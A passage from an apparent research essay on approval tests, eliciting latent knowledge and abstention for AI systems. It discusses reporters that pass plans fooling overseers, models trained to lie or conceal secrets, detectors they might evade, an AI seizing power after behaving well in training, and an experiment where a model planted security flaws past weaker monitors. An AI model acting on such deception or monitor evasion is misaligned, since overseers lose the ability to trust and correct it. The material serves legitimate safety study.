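Suppose the search finds 100 plans whose footage shows a safe diamond. Twenty stop the thief, 70 are tricks that a careful person would notice, and 10 are tricks that nobody would notice. A translating reporter passes only the 20 that stop the thief. A human-predicting reporter also passes the 10 tricks that nobody would notice, so the diamond is stolen in a third of the 30 plans it passes.

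That is still much better than choosing among all 100. But suppose a stronger search finds 90 more tricks that nobody would notice and no more rescues. The human-predicting reporter then passes 120 plans, 100 of which are thefts. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want to deceive anyone, because the test removes only the tricks that people would notice. If developers also train the AI on which of its plans pass, they will be directly rewarding it for fooling them.

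A human-predicting reporter can also lead overseers to reject harmless plans. If a person looking at thousands of strange actuator movements would say "I have no idea whether that's safe", the reporter will predict the same uncertainty, and the overseers will reject the plan as unclear. They wanted narrow elicitation so that they could approve plans they didn't understand, but this reporter gives them roughly the judgement they would have reached without it.

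If a bad reporter approves profitable but harmful plans, the restricted system may be almost as competitive as its rival, and almost as dangerous. The system loses competitiveness when overseers realise that the reporter may be wrong and start to compensate.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues ask whether any training method could guarantee the honest result. They represent the AI's situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables joined by arrows that show what affects what. Some variables are facts about the world, one is the AI's answer, and one is the answer's score. A variable is *latent* for the developers if they can't observe it directly. The score therefore can't depend directly on a latent variable. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable.

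Their example is an AI that predicts whether code is correct. An engineer grades its predictions, and in training the engineer is always right. The AI might have learned to give the answer best supported by what it can observe, or to give the answer the engineer believes. These answers are the same throughout training, so an AI that is very good at either goal gets a perfect score. Later, the AI meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The two answers now differ, and only an AI with the first goal reports the flaw.

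The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it. If the training method selects only for optimal performance in training, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result for evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest. An engineer who always overlooks the same kind of bug makes predictable mistakes, but an occasional misclick may not be predictable. The result assumes that the AI's answer affects its score only directly, not by changing anything else the score depends on. That assumption is reasonable for a quiz but not for an approval test in which the answers determine what happens next.

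The paper also assumes that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the AI is never wrong about what it observes. Dropping these assumptions would probably make honesty harder to achieve.

The assumption of indifference is more open to dispute, because it assumes much of what the theorem concludes. A method counts as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either agent. Real training methods favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and they may favour honest ones. The theorem rules out certainty under its assumptions, but it doesn't estimate the chance of getting a human-predicting reporter, which could be 1% or 90%.

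Honesty in this sense would also be too weak for the approval test. An AI that puts the chance of a fire at 45% answers honestly when it says there will be no fire. Overseers who want 99% confidence need honest probabilities as well as honest best guesses.

### Making training favour the translating reporter

The theorem leaves developers free to use methods that aren't indifferent. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising complicated reporters, and a short list of questions might help with this. Predicting a person's answer to even one question may require a model of nearly everything the person believes, while translating one answer requires only the few concepts in that question.

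If predicting people takes 1,000 units of complexity however short the list of concepts is, and translation takes 20 units per concept, the penalty favours translation for any list with fewer than 50 concepts. But translation can become harder as the predictor improves. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor represents the room as molecules, then as atoms, then as fields. If translating one concept took 1,200 units, the penalty would favour predicting people even if overseers asked only one question.

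Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues find it more promising. A translating reporter can reuse the predictor's inferences, while a human-predicting reporter also has to work through the human's reasoning. They also consider favouring reporters that can answer from an early stage of the predictor's computation, before it has computed the final footage. Their counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody could ever find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible could say "safe" at that point.

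Shrinking the list is therefore worth trying, but overseers couldn't tell from the answers alone whether it had worked. A shorter list would also let some bad actions through, since overseers who ask only whether anyone will be hurt will approve a theft that hurts nobody.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to vary the quality of the marking from poor to good during training, tell the model how good it is, and then ask in deployment for the answers an ideal evaluator would reward. This might draw out knowledge that ordinary marking leaves unused. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could extrapolate to a more careful human who still doesn't know about the transistors.

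Developers could also base their feedback on what happens inside the model, not just on its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future work, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case.

### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Early results from reading models' internal activity are promising. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" language models, in which simple classifiers called *probes* recovered correct answers from the models' internal activity even when their outputs were wrong. In 2023, researchers also built benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering, such as placing a photograph over a camera lens. More recent experiments have tried to draw out knowledge that a model denies having, or to detect when it is lying.

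In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing her gender when asked. The most effective techniques to uncover the secret were *prefill attacks*, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and lets it continue. This is encouraging, but the auditor had to guess a single secret that the researchers already knew. A reporter would need to be right about a different plan every time, often when nobody could check its answer.

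Lies are harder to detect when a model has been trained to tell them. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first told 31 models to lie about trivia they knew. Four kinds of lie detector worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they still believed what they were concealing. One model used feminine endings when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

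Each detector's score was its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Two of the detectors were probes, and a third used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. These three had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies induced by prompts, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on lies induced by training. The best of the three was a probe that reads the model's activity as the model answers the question "did you lie?"

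The fourth detector, a separate model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave it an advantage. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other checks. None of the models had trained against the detectors, so a system under pressure to evade them could lower these scores further.

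Asking a model whether it lied is sometimes surprisingly effective. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that having a censored model classify its own responses is a strong baseline for lie detection. Fine-tuning for general honesty improved on this baseline for one of two models.

These detectors may miss a reporter that only predicts what a person would think, because its internal activity may contain nothing that marks the answer as false. Experiments on whether honest answers carry over from easy tasks to hard ones are more directly relevant.

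*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that learn from easy labelled examples and methods that use no labels, mostly on Llama models from 2024. The results suggest that methods meant to find the truth can find somebody's opinion instead. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another test, the model had to judge whether statements from a fact-checking site were true. The predictions of nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

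Another of their tests is closer to the approval test. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on commands that were 99% or 100% safe. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No method trained on those commands scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on easy labelled examples scored 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. An approval test that relied on these methods would often get a "yes" or "no" when it should get "unclear".

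*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the most optimistic result, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without any human labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. So a model's own knowledge can replace a lot of human labelling. But researchers could check this assistant on tasks with known standards. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such a check, a method may fail silently until it fails catastrophically.

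### A hundred refusals for each harm

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions, one of which is harmful, and the approval test catches nearly all harmful actions but wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones. The test will almost certainly stop the harmful action, but it will also refuse about 100 harmless ones. Even a low error rate produces many more false refusals than correct ones when nearly all the proposed actions are harmless.

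Less reliable answers make the ratio worse. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the published code set the threshold, and the corrected catch rate is 73.2%. The table applies that rate to harmful actions, along with the catch rates implied by balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.50 if false alarms stay at 1%. The table is only an illustration, since detecting a lie isn't the same as detecting a harmful plan.

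| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions refused for each harmful one stopped | Harmful actions missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | About 100 | Almost none |
| 73% | About 137 | 27 |
| 31% | About 320 | 69 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 99 |

A hundred false refusals may reduce the system's performance very little. If the system chooses among 100 alternative plans and the test refuses 1% of them at random, the average loss is under 1%, even when the plans' values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5. The system loses nothing when the best plan passes, which happens 99% of the time.

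The loss is much greater when the actions are steps in the same job. If a job takes 100 steps and the test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing each one, about 63% of jobs will have at least one false refusal. In each of those jobs, the AI has to stop, find another route or wait for a person, while an unrestricted rival can carry on.

Overseers can recover some of the refused actions by reviewing them. At 15 minutes each, 100 reviews take 25 hours. A drug company might easily spare that time, but reviewing at that pace might be impossible for a system that makes 10,000 decisions a minute. Review also works only when a person can tell whether the action is safe, so it helps least with the incomprehensible plans that the reporter was supposed to make usable.

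The alternative is a stricter threshold, which helps if the reporter is basically honest but makes random errors. It helps much less if overseers doubt which kind of reporter they have. Let $t$ be their confidence, after hearing a "yes", that the reporter is the translating kind. Let $p$ be the probability it reports, which is accurate if it is the translating kind, and let $b$ be the chance that a plan is safe when all they know is that it looks safe to people. Their overall confidence in the plan should be

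$$tp+(1-t)b.$$

With $t=0.95$ and $b=0.8$, a reported probability of 99.9% leaves overseers about 98.9% confident, and a reported probability of 100% leaves them exactly 99% confident. With $t=0.9$, their confidence can never exceed 98%, so if they required 99% overall, they would have to reject every such plan, whatever the reporter answered. They would need to find better evidence about the reporter, accept more risk, or limit the system to plans they can judge without the reporter.

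## When should the system refuse to act in unfamiliar situations?

Even a perfectly truthful reporter will often be unsure about the effects of something nobody has tried. A system that refuses whenever it is unsure gives up most new technology, but it will eventually make a mistake it can't undo if it never refuses. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied when a system should refuse, and most of their answers assume that refusing is safe.

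### The price of a refusal

C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading printed characters, worked out when such a machine should decline to guess. Applied to actions, *Chow's rule* compares the expected harm from acting with the cost of refusing. If $p$ is the probability of harm, $H$ is what the harm would cost, and $R$ is the cost of refusing, the system should act only when

$$pH<R,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p<\frac{R}{H}.$$

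If harm is 100 times as costly as a refusal, the threshold is 1%.

Suppose a system has no experience with a new kind of action, so it estimates a 2% chance of harm for every action of that kind. If each refusal loses 1 unit of value and each harm loses 100, the system will refuse every such action. Refusing 1,000 of them loses 1,000 units, while taking them would lose about 2,000, so refusing is correct given the system's information.

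But the 2% risk may be an average. Perhaps 900 of the actions carry a risk of 0.1% and the other 100 carry a risk of 19.1%. A system that could tell them apart would take the 900, at an expected loss of 90, and refuse the 100, at a loss of 100. Its total loss would be 190, while refusing all the actions loses 1,000. About four fifths of the loss from refusing every new action therefore comes from not knowing which ones are dangerous.

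To decide whether to act, the system only needs to know whether the risk is above or below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a refusal that is a fifth as bad as an error. The system should then answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, and it doesn't need to find out whether it is 88% or 96% sure. Overseers can save effort by investigating only the actions close to the threshold.

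The cost of refusing can also vary by case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) defines it as a function of the case. In the SmartVault, refusing to act does almost no harm on a quiet night but may lose the diamond when a thief is at the door.

Chow's rule gives the best possible decisions only if the probability estimates are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact estimates impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

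### Coverage and error

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which a system acts. Raising the threshold for acceptable risk increases both coverage and harm. Suppose a system must decide whether to take each of 1,000 actions. The risk of harm is 0.1% for 600 of them, 2% for 300, and 10% for 100. Each harm causes a loss of 100.

| Rule | Coverage | Expected harms | Total cost if a refusal costs 1 | Total cost if a refusal costs 5 |
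|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Act if the risk is below 1% | 60% | 0.6 | 460 | 2,060 |
| Act if the risk is below 5% | 90% | 6.6 | 760 | 1,160 |
| Act always | 100% | 16.6 | 1,660 | 1,660 |

When each refusal counts as a loss of 1, the 1% threshold gives the lowest expected loss of these rules. When it counts as 5, the 5% threshold does, but the expected number of harms is eleven times as high. A strong rival can increase the loss from refusing, since it may take the opportunities the operator misses. An operator who follows Chow's rule correctly will then accept more harm, even though the actions are no safer than before.

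Better predictions can improve coverage without a looser rule. If further study showed that 200 of the actions rated at 2% were as safe as the 600, the system could take them under the stricter rule. Their expected harms would total only 0.2.

### When the mix of cases changes

A 1% threshold is useful only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 1% of the actions assigned a 1% risk are in fact harmful. Calibration is an average over a particular mix of cases, so a distribution shift can break it even if the system itself doesn't change.

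Suppose a warehouse system assigns two kinds of job the same 0.5% risk because it can't tell them apart. Stacking boxes has a true risk of 0.1% and makes up 95% of the jobs. Moving chemicals has a true risk of 8.1% and makes up the other 5%. The average risk is 0.5%, so the estimate is calibrated. Then the company buys a chemical store, and half of its jobs now involve moving chemicals. The average risk rises to 4.1%, but the system still reports 0.5% and approves every job.

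In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) note that a system trained to read lung scans before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19, because its training data contained none. They also point out that an adversary who finds a single mistake can exploit it indefinitely. For example, a spammer who discovers that a coloured rectangle gets an explicit image past a filter can add one to every such image. A system's own search for plans can exploit a mistake in the same way, without any adversary.

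### Refusing what the training data can't settle

Goldwasser and colleagues have a method for deciding which new cases to refuse. It needs labelled examples from familiar situations and a batch of unlabelled examples from unfamiliar ones.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier that agrees with it on almost all the familiar examples but disagrees on many of the new ones.
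3. Refuse every case on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until there is no such classifier left to find.

If two classifiers fit the training data equally well and disagree about a new case, the training data can't show which one is right. In one test, a system trained on handwritten lower-case letters received a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. Most of the characters it refused were capitals.

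Let $r_P$ be the share of familiar cases that the system refuses, and $e_Q$ the share of new cases that it classifies wrongly. With high probability, the method keeps

$$r_P+e_Q\le\varepsilon$$

for a small $\varepsilon$ that shrinks as the training data grows. The system therefore seldom refuses anything familiar and seldom makes a mistake on anything new. The method can't promise to refuse few of the new cases. The bound on that share, $r_Q$, is

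$$r_Q\le r_P+|P-Q|_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where the last term, the *total variation distance*, measures how far the new mix of cases differs from the old one, from 0 to 1. If a quarter of the new cases are unlike anything in training and the rest follow the old pattern, the distance is 0.25. A system that refuses 1% of familiar cases might then refuse up to 26% of the new ones. If every case is unlike the training data, the bound is useless, because the system might refuse them all.

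The guarantee also requires much more data than ordinary learning. The error falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ rather than $d/n$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the possible classifiers and $n$ is the number of examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 1% with $d=10$ takes 100,000 examples instead of 1,000. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in general.

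They assume that the correct classification of a case never changes, and that it follows a rule from a known class of limited complexity. In the approval test, the description of each action would have to include everything that affects whether the action is harmful. Driving a lorry downhill may be safe until somebody fits cheaper, weaker brakes. If the description left out the brakes, the same case would have two different correct classifications.

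The method also needs its batch of new cases in advance, and *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that this is provably necessary. A search that produces many candidate plans at once could supply such a batch. One version of the guarantee holds even when an adversary who knows the classifier picks the cases. But the guarantee limits only the average error over the batch. If one harmful plan in a batch of 100 passes, the error rate is 1%, yet the system will carry out that plan if it ranks highest.

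### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also be careful about its whole plan. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a chosen fraction $\beta$ of the total probability. Then it picks the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case among them,

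$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is that set of models and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of following $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

In this invented example, the agent has three models and two plans, with values between 0 and 1.

| Model | Probability | Value of plan X | Value of plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 36% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
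| C | 4% | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would choose plan X, which has the higher average. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimistic agent considers models A and B and chooses plan Y, because its worst case is 0.5. With $\beta=0.97$, it also considers model C, and both plans are worthless in the worst case. The agent then hands the decision to a *mentor*, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It may also hand over the decision when it estimates that the mentor could do much better.

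Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. Let $w_E$ be the probability that the agent initially gives to a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops forever if event $E$ happens. The chance that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

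$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 99.999999%. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, which helps with disasters that no question on the overseers' list covers.

This protection also applies to good events. The first cure for a disease is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave it to the mentor. The agent can still do familiar things better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the agent learns to choose the more rewarding one more often. Such a system might run an existing factory very well but be slow to invent a new kind.

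The results assume that a correct model of the real world is among those the agent considers and that the rewards it receives stay above some positive minimum. The agent also needs far too much computation to build except in very simple cases. And the results describe what happens eventually but not how long it takes, which a developer with competitors would need to know.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

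Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out how often an agent would have to ask for help. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Its payoff for the step is the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the payoffs multiply across steps, so even a low average error rate can be fatal. An agent that takes a 0.5% risk 1,000 times has less than a 1% chance of avoiding disaster.

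Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action. What the agent learns by asking in one section doesn't help in the others, so if there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

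The agent can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The second condition is *local generalization*. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$ at step $t$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the condition is

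$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. The agent mostly follows what it has learned, but asks if it can't recall the mentor choosing the same action in a similar enough situation. The extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks then both fall towards zero.

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reward. In one example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't safely experiment to find out which is better, but a mentor can tell it. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that ends up in the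 low-reward state gets no credit for doing as well as possible there.

Over $T$ steps, both the number of requests and the reward lost relative to the mentor grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The 2024 method, which aimed only to avoid catastrophe, had the larger exponent $(4n+1)/(4n+2)$ for requests. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the bounds grow and doesn't predict how often a real system would ask.

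| Dimensions | Share of the first million steps with a request, 2024 bound | The same, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

Under the same simplification, the 2025 bound falls to 1% after a hundred million steps with one dimension, and after $10^{44}$ steps with ten. Ten dimensions require so many more steps because an agent that starts with no knowledge has to ask about every region of a space that grows enormously with each dimension. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent data at the start could greatly improve the bounds. A real system would have such data, so these figures are probably much too pessimistic.

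Other assumptions make the results too optimistic. The agent has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has one. It also has to observe everything relevant about its situation, and its designers have to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

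The most serious limitation for competitiveness may be that the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor is a human manager and the rival is an AI that manages much better than any human, the restricted company can lose its market even if the guarantee holds.

### Unusual reasons as the trigger

A detector that reacts to anything new would stop the SmartVault's system when a guard arrived in a different uniform. ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection is a narrower trigger because it checks whether a good-looking outcome has its normal explanation. It would ignore the uniform but still make the system abstain if a photograph covered the camera lens.

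The difference in coverage could be large. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposed actions involve something new. Of these, 280 would succeed for ordinary reasons, 15 would succeed for new reasons, and 5 are tricks. A system that abstains from anything new refuses all 300, while one that perfectly detects unusual reasons refuses only the last 20.

The 15 good actions the system refuses may be among the most valuable, because a real invention often works for a reason that nothing in the training data relied on. Vaniver, commenting on ARC's post, thought the typical important case would look more like wanting to do things for unusual reasons.

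The trigger can also miss a danger. If an AI behaved well in training only to gain power later, it might seize that power for the same reason it behaved well, and a detector that looks for new reasons might not flag it.

Tests so far use much simpler cases. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes language models that the research group trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". Bob's answers were sometimes right, so a detector had to notice how the model reached an answer as well as whether it was correct. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* reports that in the 2025 experiments on such models, detectors separated normal from anomalous behaviour well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. It concludes that the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses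 will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. An approval test for powerful AI would be a high-stakes use.

### Choosing between acting and asking

Designers can also try to give the AI a reason to ask at the right times. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a pretrained AI that proposes an action at every step. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee it.

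| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the system down |

Overman and Bayati assume that the human can't stop an AI that has chosen to act, to represent settings where forced intervention is impossible or too expensive. Safety in their setup therefore depends on whether the AI chooses to ask.

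Their main theorem gives conditions under which the AI can take more autonomy without harming the human. The game must be a *Markov potential game*, which means that a single shared quantity $\Phi$ tracks both players' incentives. Whenever either player changes its own policy, its value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. The human's value is then

$$V^H=\Phi+U^H,$$

where $U^H$ depends only on the AI's policy. The second condition is that $U^H$ doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to acting, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Now suppose the AI gains by making that switch in some situation. $\Phi$ must have risen by the amount of its gain, and $U^H$ hasn't fallen, so the human can't be worse off.

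Giving both players the same reward satisfies both conditions. In one of their simulations, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always makes the action safe and has no later effects, asking is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%, which again follows Chow's rule. The AI in these simulations learned to ask mainly where there was danger, although a language model played the human in the more realistic tests.

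The conditions are demanding. An AI that cares about something the human doesn't, such as finishing quickly, may gain from autonomy while the human loses. Overman and Bayati therefore treat the conditions as specifications for designers, and they also work out what remains when the conditions hold only approximately. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, an AI's profitable switch from asking to acting can cost the human at most

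$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 40. A difference no larger than the cost of one question could therefore permit a loss almost as large as the 50 charged for an unsafe action. The bound is a worst case, but it means that designers have to match the rewards very closely to get much assurance from it.

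### When no fallback is safe

All these methods require a fallback for when the system refuses to act. In the SmartVault, neither doing nothing nor handing control to a human operator would reliably stop the thief.

Real machines have the same problem. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, as a precaution after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

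Chow's rule still works in such cases if the penalty for refusing includes the harm that follows. If there is a 60% chance of losing the diamond by doing nothing, the rule allows any plan with a lower chance of losing it, so it no longer keeps the risk near 1%. The other results depend on the fallback in different ways.

| Result | What remains if no fallback is safe |
|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | The system still makes few wrong classifications, but its refusals may do any amount of harm |
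| Cohen and Hutter | The agent still probably doesn't cause unprecedented events itself, but the mentor may |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | The agent still does nearly as well as the mentor, however bad the mentor is |
| Overman and Bayati, on autonomy | A profitable move from asking to acting still doesn't harm the human, if both conditions hold |
| Overman and Bayati, on safety | The promise of no unsafe actions fails |

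The table omits mechanistic anomaly detection because the method has no comparable guarantee to lose. The system could use it to decide when to abstain, but not what to do next.

Overman and Bayati guarantee safety only if at least one combination of AI and human policies never leads to an unsafe action. They also bound the performance lost on the AI's original task, but only if each correction loses little value. If each correction loses at most $\varepsilon$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. Shutting the system down meets this condition only when stopping is nearly as good as carrying on, which may be true when the system is drafting letters but not when it is holding a door shut against a thief.

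Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This is sensible advice when every developer follows it. But if a careful developer stays out and a less careful one doesn't, the application still goes ahead, and the careful developer has no influence over how it is built.

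Waiting gives a rival an advantage even when the fallback harms nobody. None of these models includes a competitor as a separate player. A model could treat the rival as part of the environment, but under the guarantees that compare an agent with its mentor, the agent would still count as successful if its mentor would have lost the race too. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee does not penalize refusing new cases.

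Overseers can sometimes make a fallback safer before they need it. A steel shutter that closes whenever the SmartVault's system abstains might reduce the chance of losing the diamond from 60% to 3%. The system could then refuse a plan with a 5% risk, which it would have had to accept without the shutter. A developer can also keep enough money in reserve to survive a few months' delay, though its rivals can spend the same amount on growing.

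## What have experiments measured about the price of caution?

No published experiment seems to have compared a restricted system with an otherwise equal unrestricted one. The closest experiments put some other check between an AI agent and its actions and measure how much work the agent still gets done.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have several weak AI overseers score the actions a stronger agent proposes. Their method adjusts the weight of those scores until the agent breaks the rules at roughly the rate its designers chose to accept.

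### A penalty that rises after each violation

The agent starts with a list of candidate actions, which always includes a fallback action $a_0$. Each candidate $a$ has a utility $U(a)$, which measures how much the agent favours it. Overseers $q_1,\dots,q_N$ then score every candidate, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's:

$$\Delta(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)|.$$

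The agent takes the candidate with the highest $U(a)-\lambda\Delta(a)$. If the weight $\lambda$ is zero, the agent ignores the overseers. If $\lambda$ is high enough, the agent always takes the fallback. For example, suppose a patch (a proposed code change) has a utility of 0.9 and a penalty of 1.5, and the fallback has a utility of 0.2. The agent chooses the patch if $\lambda$ is below about 0.47.

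After step $t$, the method needs to know the loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't. It then updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target violation rate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\eta=0.3$, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one violation, which is why the rate tends to settle near one in 20.

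Let $\lambda_0$ be the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ a weight at which the agent always takes the fallback. Overman and Bayati prove an upper limit on $R_n$, the share of violations among the first $n$ actions:

$$R_n\le\alpha+\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_0}{\eta}\right).$$

If $\bar\lambda=3$, $\lambda_0=0$ and $\eta=0.3$, the last term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions, so a 5% target guarantees a rate of at most 8.7%. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It assumes that the fallback never counts as a violation and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other candidate from the fallback at least slightly.

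The penalty can also count against good actions, because it ignores whether overseers score an action above or below the fallback. If ten overseers each give the fallback 0.6, a patch they all score at 0.9 gets the same penalty as one they all score at 0.3.

This gets worse when overseers are poor at noticing harmful actions. Suppose every harmful action has a penalty of at least $\kappa$, and no candidate's utility exceeds the fallback's by more than $B$. Weighting the penalty by $B/\kappa$ is then enough to exclude every harmful action. But at that weight, the agent can choose a harmless action over the fallback only if the action's penalty is below $\kappa$, however useful it is. If the overseers barely notice harmful actions, $\kappa$ is small, and the agent has to give up nearly everything that looks at all different from the fallback.

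### Software tasks with planted flaws

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem. It had 9–12 turns (rounds of reading files, editing and running tests) for the most thorough patch, 5–8 for the middle one and 1–4 for the quickest, which served as the fallback. For about half of the problems, the researchers secretly told the model to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The other two patches never had a planted flaw.

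Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed each patch. Each reviewer saw four randomly chosen files from the project and scored the patch from 1 to 10 for how clean and safe it looked. The patch's utility was the number of turns divided by 12.

| Rule | Patches used with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
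| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
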